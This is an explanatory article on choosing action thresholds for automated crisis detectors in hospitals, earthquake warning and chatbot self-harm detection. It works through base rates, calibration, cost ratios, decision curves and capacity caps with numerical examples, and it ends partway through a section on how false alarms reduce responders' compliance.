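# Setting thresholds for automated crisis detection when false alarms and missed emergencies are both costly

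## What an automated crisis detector decides, and why rare emergencies make it hard

An automated crisis detector monitors a stream of information for signs of an emergency and starts a response when the signs are strong enough. Hospitals use such detectors to notice patients who are getting worse, seismic networks use them to warn of shaking, and AI companies use them to find chatbot users who may be about to harm themselves. The detector turns its measurements into a score and acts only if the score is above a fixed value, called the action threshold.

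Whoever sets the threshold chooses between two kinds of harm. A low threshold produces false alarms, which can pull a medical team away from one patient to another who didn't need them, or send police to the home of someone who was only venting. A high threshold leads to missed emergencies. Better detectors reduce both errors, but no detector in use eliminates them. Because real emergencies are rare, the tradeoff is more severe than most people expect.

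### From signal to action

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, follows a chain from signal to score to alert. It detects earthquakes that have already begun rather than predicting them, as USGS's *Earthquake early warning overview* explains. The fastest seismic waves travel at about 3.7 miles per second and generally do little damage, while the more destructive waves travel at about 2.5 miles per second. Sensors pick up the fast waves (the signal), and a processing centre estimates the earthquake's location, size and shaking intensity within seconds (the score). If the estimate passes the alert threshold, USGS issues a message, and its partners pass on an alert or start an automated action.

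An alert prompts a person, who may check it, put it off or ignore it, whereas an automated action takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail operator, describes an example in *October 16* (2025), a notice about an earthquake drill. The alarm itself sends a speed restriction to trains, which slowed to 27 miles per hour in the drill. BART's stated reason is that this "removes human response time", but it also removes human judgement, so every false alarm slows the trains.

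Whether an emergency gets a response depends on the staff who receive the alert as well as the detector. If a detector flags 90 percent of emergencies and staff act on half of those alerts, only 45 percent of emergencies get a response. The share they act on could be even lower. Clinicians' override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 percent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, although many of those overrides are correct because the alerts are wrong.

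Most of the practical experience with such thresholds comes from three settings. In hospitals, staff add up points for a patient's vital signs. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets the threshold for an urgent response at a total of 5 or 6, and for an urgent or emergency response at 7 or more. In earthquake alerting, everything from detection to alert has to happen within seconds, before strong shaking arrives. In chatbot conversations, software looks for signs of crisis in what people write, and a person may review the case before anyone outside is told. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature of this kind, which can notify a friend or relative the user has chosen.

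### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each case the detector scores has one of four outcomes. If there was an emergency, the detector either acted (a correct alarm) or did not (a missed emergency). If there was none, it either acted (a false alarm) or correctly did not act.

ShakeAlert produced a false alarm on December 4, 2025, when phones received warnings of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers: three sent false readings because of malfunctioning communications, one was faulty, and one had picked up local noise in a town. An alert for a real earthquake that is too weak to do harm where the phone is counts separately as a precautionary alert, since the detector was right about the event and wrong only about its effect there.

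Five measures describe how a detector performs and the conditions under which it works. The first four come straight from counting outcomes:

- Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies on which the system acts. Machine-learning engineers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-emergencies on which the system does not act.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the system's alarms that are real emergencies. Engineers call it precision.
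- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real emergencies.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases to which the system assigns 5 percent, about 5 percent are emergencies.

People often confuse sensitivity, the share of emergencies that set off an alarm, with positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be emergencies. The two can differ greatly, and someone who answers alarms all day experiences only the positive predictive value.

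Some of these measures also change more than others from one population to another. The medical primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, though it notes that the make-up of a population can shift them. Positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer. A detector that did well in a trial can therefore produce a larger share of false alarms in use, where crises are rarer, even if it is just as good at telling cases apart.

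### Moving the threshold

The scores of emergencies and non-emergencies overlap, because some people in danger write calmly and a message that only quotes a song lyric can look alarming. No threshold can therefore separate the two groups without errors. Lowering the threshold within the overlap catches more emergencies but also flags more non-emergencies, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Raising it does the reverse.

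Statisticians draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis shows sensitivity and the horizontal axis shows the share of non-emergencies that set off an alarm, which is one minus specificity. As *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains, each point on the curve represents a different threshold applied to the same group of patients. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system never acts, to the top right, where it is so low that the system always acts. A useless test gives a straight diagonal between those corners, and a good one bends towards the top left.

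The area under the curve measures how well the detector separates the two groups across all thresholds, from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. It doesn't show which threshold to use. According to *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs*, that depends on the test's purpose: a screening programme that sends people for further tests can favour finding as many cases as possible, whereas a result that will decide someone's treatment requires more confidence that a positive is real. The next section shows how to calculate a threshold using the ratio between the harms of a missed emergency and a false alarm.

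Real detectors can miss many emergencies when the threshold is set high. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Where a study reported several thresholds, the analysis used the one that flags the top 5 percent of scores, a common choice in that literature. Across the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients rather than selecting cases and controls, specificity was 93 to 95 percent. Sensitivity was only 45 or 46 percent, which means the algorithms failed to flag more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

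### A base-rate calculation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. Because ChatGPT has so many users, even 0.15 percent is a large group, which the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts at 1.2 million people a week.

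At a rate of 0.15 percent, 1,500 of every one million weekly users show the indicators and 998,500 do not. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the 998,500, or 9,985 people. About 12 percent of its 11,335 alarms would be correct. The sensitivity and specificity here are illustrative, and OpenAI's own system may do better or worse.

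The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The result is low because people without the indicators outnumber people with them by about 666 to 1, so even a small error rate in the larger group can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a detector that found all 1,500 would still be right in only 13 percent of its alarms. Better specificity helps more, but it would have to reach about 99.86 percent before half the alarms were right.

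OpenAI draws the same conclusion about its own work in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that base rate, the assumed detector would find 90 of the 100 sick people in a million and flag 9,999 healthy ones.

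The table holds the base rate at 0.15 percent and varies the threshold. The sensitivity and specificity in each row are again assumptions, chosen to lie on a plausible ROC curve.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
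| Low | 95% | 97% | 1,425 | 75 | 29,955 | 4.5% |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one finds 300 more people and adds about 30 false alarms for each. Going from the middle to the low one finds another 75 and adds about 266 for each. Someone moving a threshold needs to know how many false alarms come with each additional person found, and the average quality of the alarms doesn't show this. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. At that scale, even the middle threshold would produce about nine million false alarms a week. That may be acceptable if each one only adds a helpline number to a reply, but it almost certainly is not if each one goes to a human reviewer or a relative.

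A detector's accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per message or per person. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. If the assumed detector were applied to single messages, about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct. People who send many messages are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If each harmless message had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm, someone who sent 100 in a week would have a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one. Errors on one person's messages are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would differ, but specificity per message is still a poor guide to how many people the system will wrongly flag.

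The base rate is hard to measure when emergencies are rare. Counting every alarm from the assumed detector as a real case would give a base rate of 1.1 percent, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15 percent. OpenAI similarly writes that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

### How good detectors are, and how good they would need to be

Detectors can be compared by their positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. It is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of an emergency, and for the assumed detector it is 90. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculated that raising a 1 percent base rate to a probability of 10, 25 or 50 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99. Spittal and colleagues found pooled ratios of 6.5 to 9.9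 for algorithms that forecast events months or years ahead. That is harder than recognising a statement of intent in a conversation, so their ratios do not carry over directly, but they do suggest that 90 is a generous assumption.

Spittal and colleagues also show that positive predictive value depends on the population and the outcome being predicted. With a likelihood ratio of 10, it is 0.1 percent for suicide within a year in the general population, 17 percent for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66 percent for repeated self-harm in that same group.

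Impressive published figures therefore need checking, because many studies test a detector on a sample with roughly as many cases as non-cases. One, listed in the review as Cansel 2023, compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls in Turkey. Cases made up 45 percent of the sample, and 83.5 percent of the positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity (77.6 percent) and specificity (87.5 percent) but a base rate of 0.15 percent, fewer than 1 percent of the positive results would be correct.

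Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Fanshawe and Fazel agree that nobody should use such a tool alone to allocate care, but argue that learning that a person's risk has risen from 1 percent to between 5 and 10 percent can still be informative alongside a clinical assessment, for instance as a reason to draw up a safety plan. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a low positive predictive value rules out expensive or coercive responses to an alarm but still allows inexpensive, harmless ones.

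### Indicators of intent and imminent emergencies

The 1,500 users in the calculation show explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, but an imminent emergency is rarer still. How much rarer depends on how "imminent" is defined, because fewer events fall within a shorter period. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) modelled this for patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals, using a sensitivity of 56 percent and a specificity of 79 percent. For each correct prediction, there were about 77 false positives when predicting suicide within a year, about 660 within a week and about 4,600 within a day. The one-day figure rests on a rough proxy for the daily suicide rate and is meant only as an order of magnitude, but if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the ratio must rise as suicides become rarer over shorter periods.

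Teismann and colleagues also cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. People who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day at the start were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but about 99.7 percent of the people with near-daily thoughts did not die by suicide.

None of this means the 1,500 were false alarms. Someone who describes a plan to die needs a response now, whatever would have happened later, and Teismann and colleagues favour responding to a person's present state over forecasting an outcome. But a threshold has meaning only once its owner has written down which event counts as an emergency. A system that offers support can reasonably count stated intent, but calling an ambulance implies something closer to imminent danger, so the base rate will be much lower, and so will the positive predictive value.

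### Calibration, and two ways to change the number of alarms

A score need not be a probability, so a hospital total of 7 does not mean a 7 percent chance of anything. Even when a system states a probability, it can rank cases correctly but get the probabilities wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models for estimating ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.771 and 0.776, but the first was well calibrated and the second overestimated risk. With the same 20 percent threshold, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second selected 206.

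A change of setting is a common cause of inaccurate risk estimates. Van Calster and colleagues note that an algorithm developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is less common. A crisis detector trained on a sample with many emergencies can likewise overestimate risk where emergencies are rarer.

Suppose a hospital calls a team whenever a patient's estimated risk of collapse reaches 10 percent, then finds that the true risk is half the estimate. It could halve the estimates and keep the threshold at 10 percent, or leave the estimates alone and raise the threshold to 20 percent. Both changes produce the same calls, but raising the threshold makes it look as if the hospital has changed how likely a collapse must be to justify a call, which nobody intended. A doctor who later saw the 20 percent threshold would conclude that, in borderline cases, the hospital accepts four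 needless calls for each needed one, when it actually accepts nine.

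## Deriving the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Whether a hospital should accept nine needless calls for each needed one depends on how much harm a needless call does compared with a missed collapse. The system's owner can use decision theory to turn that comparison into a threshold by taking five steps in order: defining the emergency, defining the action, listing who bears each harm, assigning a number to the harm of each of the four outcomes, and calculating the threshold.

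### From the action to the four costs

The definition of the emergency needs to include both an event and a period, such as cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The action needs to be defined too, since a probability that justifies a phone call may not justify an ambulance. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) note in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that a decision to operate typically calls for a higher threshold than a decision to order an MRI scan. One of the myths they reject is that a statistician can calculate the best threshold directly from the data. The data contain scores and outcomes, but no measure of how bad each outcome is.

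A model that predicts deaths among neurocritical-care patients illustrates the problem of setting a threshold without defining what action a flag should trigger. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that nearly 70 percent of the patients it classed as high risk in an outside dataset survived to discharge. That many false alarms might be tolerable if a flag led to an extra review by a senior doctor, but would be disastrous if doctors took it as a reason to withdraw life support. The paper warns against using the threshold to limit treatment and calls for studies that define an action.

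The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents some heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1 percent of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, its benefit matches its harm at a heart attack risk of 10 percent. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

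The two errors harm different people. A false alarm can frighten or stigmatise the person flagged, use responders' time and delay help for someone else. A missed emergency harms the person in danger and those close to them, or a stranger if the danger is violence. Wynants and colleagues suggest counting false positives more heavily where waiting lists are long, because each one delays treatment for a patient who needs it. They also note that physicians' judgements of outcomes tend to differ from those of patients, whose views matter more.

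Their worked example uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Each cost is a rough estimate of the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe illness after that outcome:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors intervene | Correct alarm: 15 | False alarm: 5 |
| Doctors do not intervene | Missed emergency: 95 | Correct silence: 0 |

A correct alarm has a cost because some women die or become severely ill even when doctors find the cancer early, and because treatment itself does harm. A false alarm has a cost of 5 because surgery on a benign tumour can cause complications. Correct silence has a cost of 0 because the ultrasound scan used for the estimate is very safe.

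Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that all four costs need the same baseline. Without one, it is easy to count a benefit twice. For example, if treatment cuts the harm from the cancer from 95 to 15, someone might enter the missed cancer as a cost of 95 and the detected cancer as a gain of 80. The gap between the two would then be 175 instead of 80, and the calculated threshold would fall by more than half.

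### The rule

Let p be the probability of an emergency in a particular case. The average cost of each choice is:

cost of acting = p × correct alarm cost + (1 − p) × false alarm cost

cost of not acting = p × missed emergency cost + (1 − p) × correct silence cost

Acting is cheaper when what it saves in an emergency, weighted by p, exceeds what it wastes otherwise, weighted by 1 − p. Rearranging gives the rule in terms of odds. Act when:

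p ÷ (1 − p) > (false alarm cost − correct silence cost) ÷ (missed emergency cost − correct alarm cost)

The right-hand side is the cost ratio, which is the net harm of a false alarm divided by the net harm of a missed emergency. In the ovarian example it is (5 − 0) ÷ (95 − 15) = 5/80, or 1 to 16. Odds of 1 to 16 are a probability of 1 in 17, so the threshold is 5.9 percent. For a woman with a 3 percent risk, the average harm is 5.3 with intervention and 2.85 without, so not intervening is better. At 10 percent, the average harm is 6 with intervention and 9.5 without, so intervening is better.

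The ratio also means that finding one cancer is worth 16 false alarms. That limit applies to borderline cases. The average over all alarms is usually much better, because many flagged cases lie far above the threshold. When Wynants and colleagues applied a 6 percent threshold to their data, in which 41 percent of the women had cancer, 64 percent of the positive results were correct, which is fewer than one false alarm per cancer found.

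The rule assumes that a mistake does more harm than a correct decision. If a false alarm did no more harm than correctly staying silent, the system should act every time, and if acting did nothing for people in an emergency, it should never act. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested the ADNEX cancer-risk model on 894 women and found that it underestimated their risk. They treated a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of 10 percent, but the threshold that did the least total harm in their data was 6 percent. The difference reflects errors in the estimates (and perhaps chance), so it is no reason to give missed cancers more weight.

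The base rate does not appear in the rule, so if emergencies become rarer, the probabilities should fall but the threshold should stay the same. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that emergencies and non-emergencies each look the same as before. Suppose a detector was developed where 10 percent of cases are emergencies, and it gives a case a 30 percent probability of being one. Where only 1 percent are emergencies, the odds for the same case are one-eleventh as high, and the probability is about 3.7 percent. If the harms are the same in both settings, the threshold is 5.9 percent in both, and the system would act in the first but not in the second.

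### The cost–loss rule as a special case

Weather forecasters use a simpler version in which protective action costs C whether or not the storm comes, and a storm without protection causes a loss L. The four costs are C for a correct alarm, C for a false alarm, L for a missed emergency and 0 for correct silence. The general rule then gives threshold odds of C to L − C, which means acting when p is greater than C ÷ L.

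*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this to Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, and a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his warnings might be false. This holds only if the villagers keep responding.

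The simple cost–loss rule also assumes that action prevents the whole loss. For the ovarian figures, it ignores the loss of 15 for a correct alarm and gives a threshold of 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3 percent. This is close to the full answer of 5.9 percent because treatment prevents most of the harm. If treatment were much weaker and a correct alarm still carried a loss of 75, the net benefit of finding a cancer would be only 20 and the threshold would be 20 percent, but the simple rule would still give 5.3 percent. The rule therefore sets the threshold too low for a crisis service that often arrives too late or that the person in danger refuses to talk to.

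### Net benefit and decision curves

The cost ratio can also be used to compare two detectors, or two settings of one detector. Net benefit counts the emergencies caught and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them at the accepted rate:

net benefit = emergencies caught − false alarms × cost ratio

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cases are emergencies and a detector has two settings. The sensitive setting catches 8 emergencies with 60 false alarms, and the strict setting catches 6 with 20. If one missed emergency is as bad as 16 false alarms, the sensitive setting scores 8 − 60 ÷ 16 = 4.25 and the strict setting scores 6 − 20 ÷ 16 = 4.75. The strict setting is better by the equivalent of half an emergency caught per 1,000 cases.

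Adding up the original four costs gives the same answer. The total cost is 610 for the sensitive setting, 570 for the strict setting and 950 for never acting. The difference of 40 between the two settings is half the value of catching one emergency, which is 80. The sensitive setting loses because it catches two more emergencies but raises 40 more false alarms, or 20 per extra catch, and each catch is worth only 16 false alarms.

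By the same check, an owner who accepts 16 false alarms per additional person found should keep the high threshold in the earlier table for chatbot conversations. The first step down from it adds about 30 false alarms per additional person found, and the second adds about 266. If the only response is to add a helpline number to a reply, an owner might reasonably accept 300, and the low threshold would then be best.

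Owners often can't settle on a single cost ratio, so analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. Each threshold determines which cases count as alarms and how heavily false alarms are weighted in the net benefit. The plot includes two default policies for comparison, acting on everyone and acting on no one.

Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical study of men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One man in ten has a high-grade cancer, and doctors must decide whom to biopsy. Among 1,000 men, a test with 40 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would find 40 of the 100 high-grade cancers and send 90 men for needless biopsies. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

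| Threshold | False alarms worth one cancer found | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 38 | 82 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −125 | 0 |

A doctor who would accept 49 needless biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 2 percent and should skip the test and biopsy every man. At a threshold of 10 or 20 percent, the test is worth using. Acting on everyone is better than acting on no one only when the threshold is below the base rate, so for rare emergencies it makes sense only if the action is almost harmless. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, finding one person in crisis would have to be worth more than 666 false alarms.

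*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that cost curves show the same trade-off in terms of expected loss. Analysts still have to judge the harms with either display. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the size of the difference between two models depends on whether the analyst counts benefits to people who receive the action or to people who are spared it. The best model is the same either way, but a claim that one model is "twice as good" may hold under only one of these counts.

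### When people disagree about the costs

Few owners can defend a figure as exact as 16. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the highest and lowest number of false positives someone would reasonably tolerate to find one true case. For ovarian cancer, they thought a very cautious person might choose a threshold as low as 1 percent. They also thought the upper limit for severe illnesses is usually no higher than 50 percent. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a narrower range for ADNEX, from 5 to 40 percent. That still runs from 19 to 1.5 false positives per cancer found. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies across the whole range, so the clinicians could agree to use the model while disagreeing about which women should have the more extensive surgery.

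A range can also settle a choice between two settings. The sensitive and strict settings above are equally good when one emergency is worth 20 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4.8 percent. The strict setting is better than never acting only if an emergency is worth more than 3.3 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of about 23 percent. The strict setting is therefore best for anyone whose threshold lies between those figures, and disagreement about the threshold matters here only when someone's falls outside that range.

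If the range does not settle the choice, the owner can average performance over it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, did this for tamoxifen, a drug that reduces the risk of breast cancer. Different authorities have recommended offering it at a risk of 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. The researchers adjusted one model to work well near 2 percent. It performed best when they averaged between 1.66 and 3 percent, but worse than its rivals when they averaged over every possible threshold, so a clinic that ranked models by the broader average would have rejected it. Averaging over the range also involves a judgement, because it gives every cost ratio in it the same weight.

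Another approach is to infer the costs from past choices of threshold. A threshold t implies that catching one emergency is worth (1 − t) ÷ t false alarms. Roulston and Smith examined the UK Met Office, which issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60 percent. Under the cost–loss rule, that threshold implies that precautions cost 60 percent as much as the damage they prevent. They thought this figure too high for severe weather and suggested that the public's tendency to ignore warnings after false alarms might explain it.

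Their example shows the weakness of the method, since an old threshold may have been a guess about public behaviour or a convenient number rather than a reflection of the harms. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* cites two intensive-care scores that both use a cut-off of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. It argues that thresholds chosen because they are easy to remember can put patients at avoidable risk. Inference also fails if the scores were badly calibrated, as in the earlier hospital example. An inferred ratio is most useful for asking the people responsible whether they meant to accept, for example, nine needless calls for each needed one.

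Disagreement is harder to resolve when the two errors harm different people. Suppose each needless operation also delays another patient's operation, a harm of 5 that the ovarian calculation left out. Including it doubles the net harm of a false alarm to 10 and raises the threshold from 5.9 to 11.1 percent. Identifying who bears each harm can therefore change the threshold as much as a better estimate of any single harm.

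Even with a complete list, adding the costs together assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another. Someone the police visit by mistake gains nothing from the rescue of a stranger. A patient deciding about their own biopsy faces both errors and can choose their own threshold, but the people a crisis detector monitors usually can't choose theirs. The expected-cost rule gives the lowest total harm for the costs supplied, but it can't establish that the harm is distributed fairly.

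### Capping one error or the number of alarms

The main alternative sets the threshold without assigning costs to the errors. The owner limits the rate of one kind of error and then minimises the other. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for testing hypotheses. A hospital might allow false alarms for no more than 2 percent of stable patients and catch as many deteriorating patients as it can within that limit. It could instead require the detector to catch at least 90 percent of emergencies and then minimise false alarms.

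A related method limits the total number of alarms. *Partial VOROS* (2025) counts both correct and false alarms toward the limit for hospital alerts, because both take up staff time. With 10 emergencies in 1,000 cases and a limit of 30 alarms, a detector that catches 6 emergencies can raise only 24 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 97.6 percent. The strict setting above stays within that limit with 26 alarms, while the sensitive setting exceeds it with 68.

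A cap is useful when the harm from an error is hard to quantify precisely. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) argues that this is true of some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain. People who cannot agree on how much harm a frightening police visit does may still agree that no more than one user in 10,000 should receive one by mistake. A cap can also protect people who would otherwise bear too much of the harm for the sake of others. Sometimes a cap is needed because capacity is limited. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a screening programme that can carry out only fifty follow-up MRI scans a day.

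That paper also proves that, under such a limit, the best policy is still to act on every case whose likelihood ratio is above a fixed cut-off. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in an emergency than in a non-emergency. The limit determines the cut-off. For a fixed base rate, each cut-off corresponds to a probability threshold and therefore to a cost ratio. An owner who uses a limit still accepts some number of false alarms for each additional emergency caught, but may never work out that number.

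If the owner of the example detector requires it to catch at least 80 percent of emergencies, only the sensitive setting qualifies, and the last two emergencies it catches bring 20 false alarms each. With a worse detector, the same rule might bring 200 for each. Van Calster and colleagues object to rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity" because, although they seem reasonable, they can imply very different thresholds depending on the specificity and the base rate.

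A fixed alarm budget has a similar problem when conditions change. If twice as many patients are deteriorating one night, a threshold derived from costs produces more alarms, but a budget allows only the same number, so the threshold has to rise when more people need help. On a quiet night, staff who treat the budget as a target will respond to patients whose risk does not justify it. Flores and colleagues note that measures for a fixed number of alarms make sense only if more people would benefit from the action than the budget can cover.

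Caps are also hard to enforce. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare outcomes, explains that a threshold tuned to meet a cap exactly on sample data still has a considerable chance of exceeding it in the wider population. To address this, the review describes ranking the scores of known non-emergencies and setting the threshold high enough in that ranking to meet the cap with a chosen level of confidence. To be 95 percent confident from the ranking alone that no more than 1 percent of non-emergencies will trigger an alarm, an owner needs at least 299 known non-emergencies, even with the threshold set above the highest score among them.

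The actual rate of false alerts can differ from the rate a threshold was set to allow. In a test on financial securities, *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) set thresholds on one set of data to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per security each year, then applied them unchanged to new data. The actual rates were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, and the system detected 11.5, 24.1 and 42.5 percent of the events, respectively. These figures are more useful to a system's owner than the allowed rate alone because they show how many more events the system could detect if more false alerts were allowed.

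The two methods work well together. The owner can derive a threshold from the costs, count the alarms it would produce and compare that number with what the responders can handle. If there are too many alarms, the threshold has to rise for now. But the owner then knows that some people whose risk would justify a response won't get one, which is an argument for hiring more staff.

### The cost ratios hidden in common performance measures

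Many developers choose a threshold by maximising a standard performance measure. This can involve a hidden judgement about harm, because three popular measures each contain a cost ratio. Accuracy is the share of all cases the detector gets right. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and equals twice the number of emergencies caught, divided by that doubled number plus the number of false alarms and the number of missed emergencies.

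The table applies all three to the example detector, with 10 emergencies in 1,000 cases.

| | Never act | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Accuracy | **99.0%** | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Youden index | 0 | 0.58 | **0.74** |
| F1 score | 0 | **0.33** | 0.21 |
| Net benefit (16 false alarms per catch) | 0 | **4.75** | 4.25 |

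Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed emergency as equally bad, so when emergencies are rare it favours switching the detector off. For calibrated probabilities, this equal weighting means a threshold of 50 percent, which is rarely appropriate in a crisis. Accuracy is still the usual metric in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

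In Wynants and colleagues' ADNEX data, the threshold with the fewest errors was 31 percent, which gave a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. The threshold derived from the costs was 6 percent, which gave a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 61 percent. For every 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, using 31 percent instead of 6 percent would miss about 41 more cancers and avoid about 142 false alarms. That is roughly 3.5 false alarms avoided per additional cancer missed, although the cost table treats finding one cancer as worth 16 false alarms.

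The Youden index was higher at the sensitive setting because it gives each group the same total weight. With 10 emergencies and 990 non-emergencies, catching one emergency offsets 99 false alarms, and the implied threshold equals the base rate of 1 percent. If emergencies became half as common, one catch would offset 199 false alarms, even though the harm from each error had not changed. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that an oncologist who used the index would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women only because the disease was more common in men. Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment and many false alarms are acceptable.

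The F1 score happened to agree with net benefit in the table, but the cost ratio it implies depends on the detector. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the detector can achieve. To maximise F1, a poor detector with a best score of 0.3 should act at 15 percent, accepting up to 5.7 false alarms for each emergency caught. If engineers improve its best score to 0.8, the threshold rises to 40 percent and the detector accepts only up to 1.5 false alarms for each emergency caught. We can expect fewer false alarms from a better detector, but a missed emergency is just as harmful as before.

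The same dependence affects individual cases. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the F1 rule would flag a case with a 10 percent probability if every other case in the batch scored lower, but not if the others all had a probability of 50 percent, because the threshold would then be about 33 percent. In a crisis service, whether someone received help could therefore depend on who else was in the batch. If a detector gives every case the same score, and so carries no information, flagging everyone maximises expected F1.

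## Allowing for people who respond less after false alarms

If a false alarm makes a nurse slower to answer the next call, it also raises the risk of a missed emergency later. The expected-cost rule leaves out this later harm because it treats every alarm as a separate event, so its threshold would be too low. The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to false alarms, and the evidence on that is mixed.

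### The model of the boy who cried wolf

In the village described earlier, where each alarm costs $60 and each loss costs $600, the 10 percent threshold allows up to 90 percent of alarms to be false. Aesop's villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms, which Roulston and Smith interpret to mean that they won't tolerate about 67 percent of alarms being false.

To model this, they add a compliance rate, q, which is the probability that people act on a warning. If C, L and p are the cost of acting, the loss and the probability of a wolf, as before, the average cost after a warning is:

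cost after a warning = q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

The best threshold is still C ÷ L unless q depends on the threshold. Villagers who ignore half of all alarms, whatever the boy does, get half the benefit and bear half the cost, so the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same.

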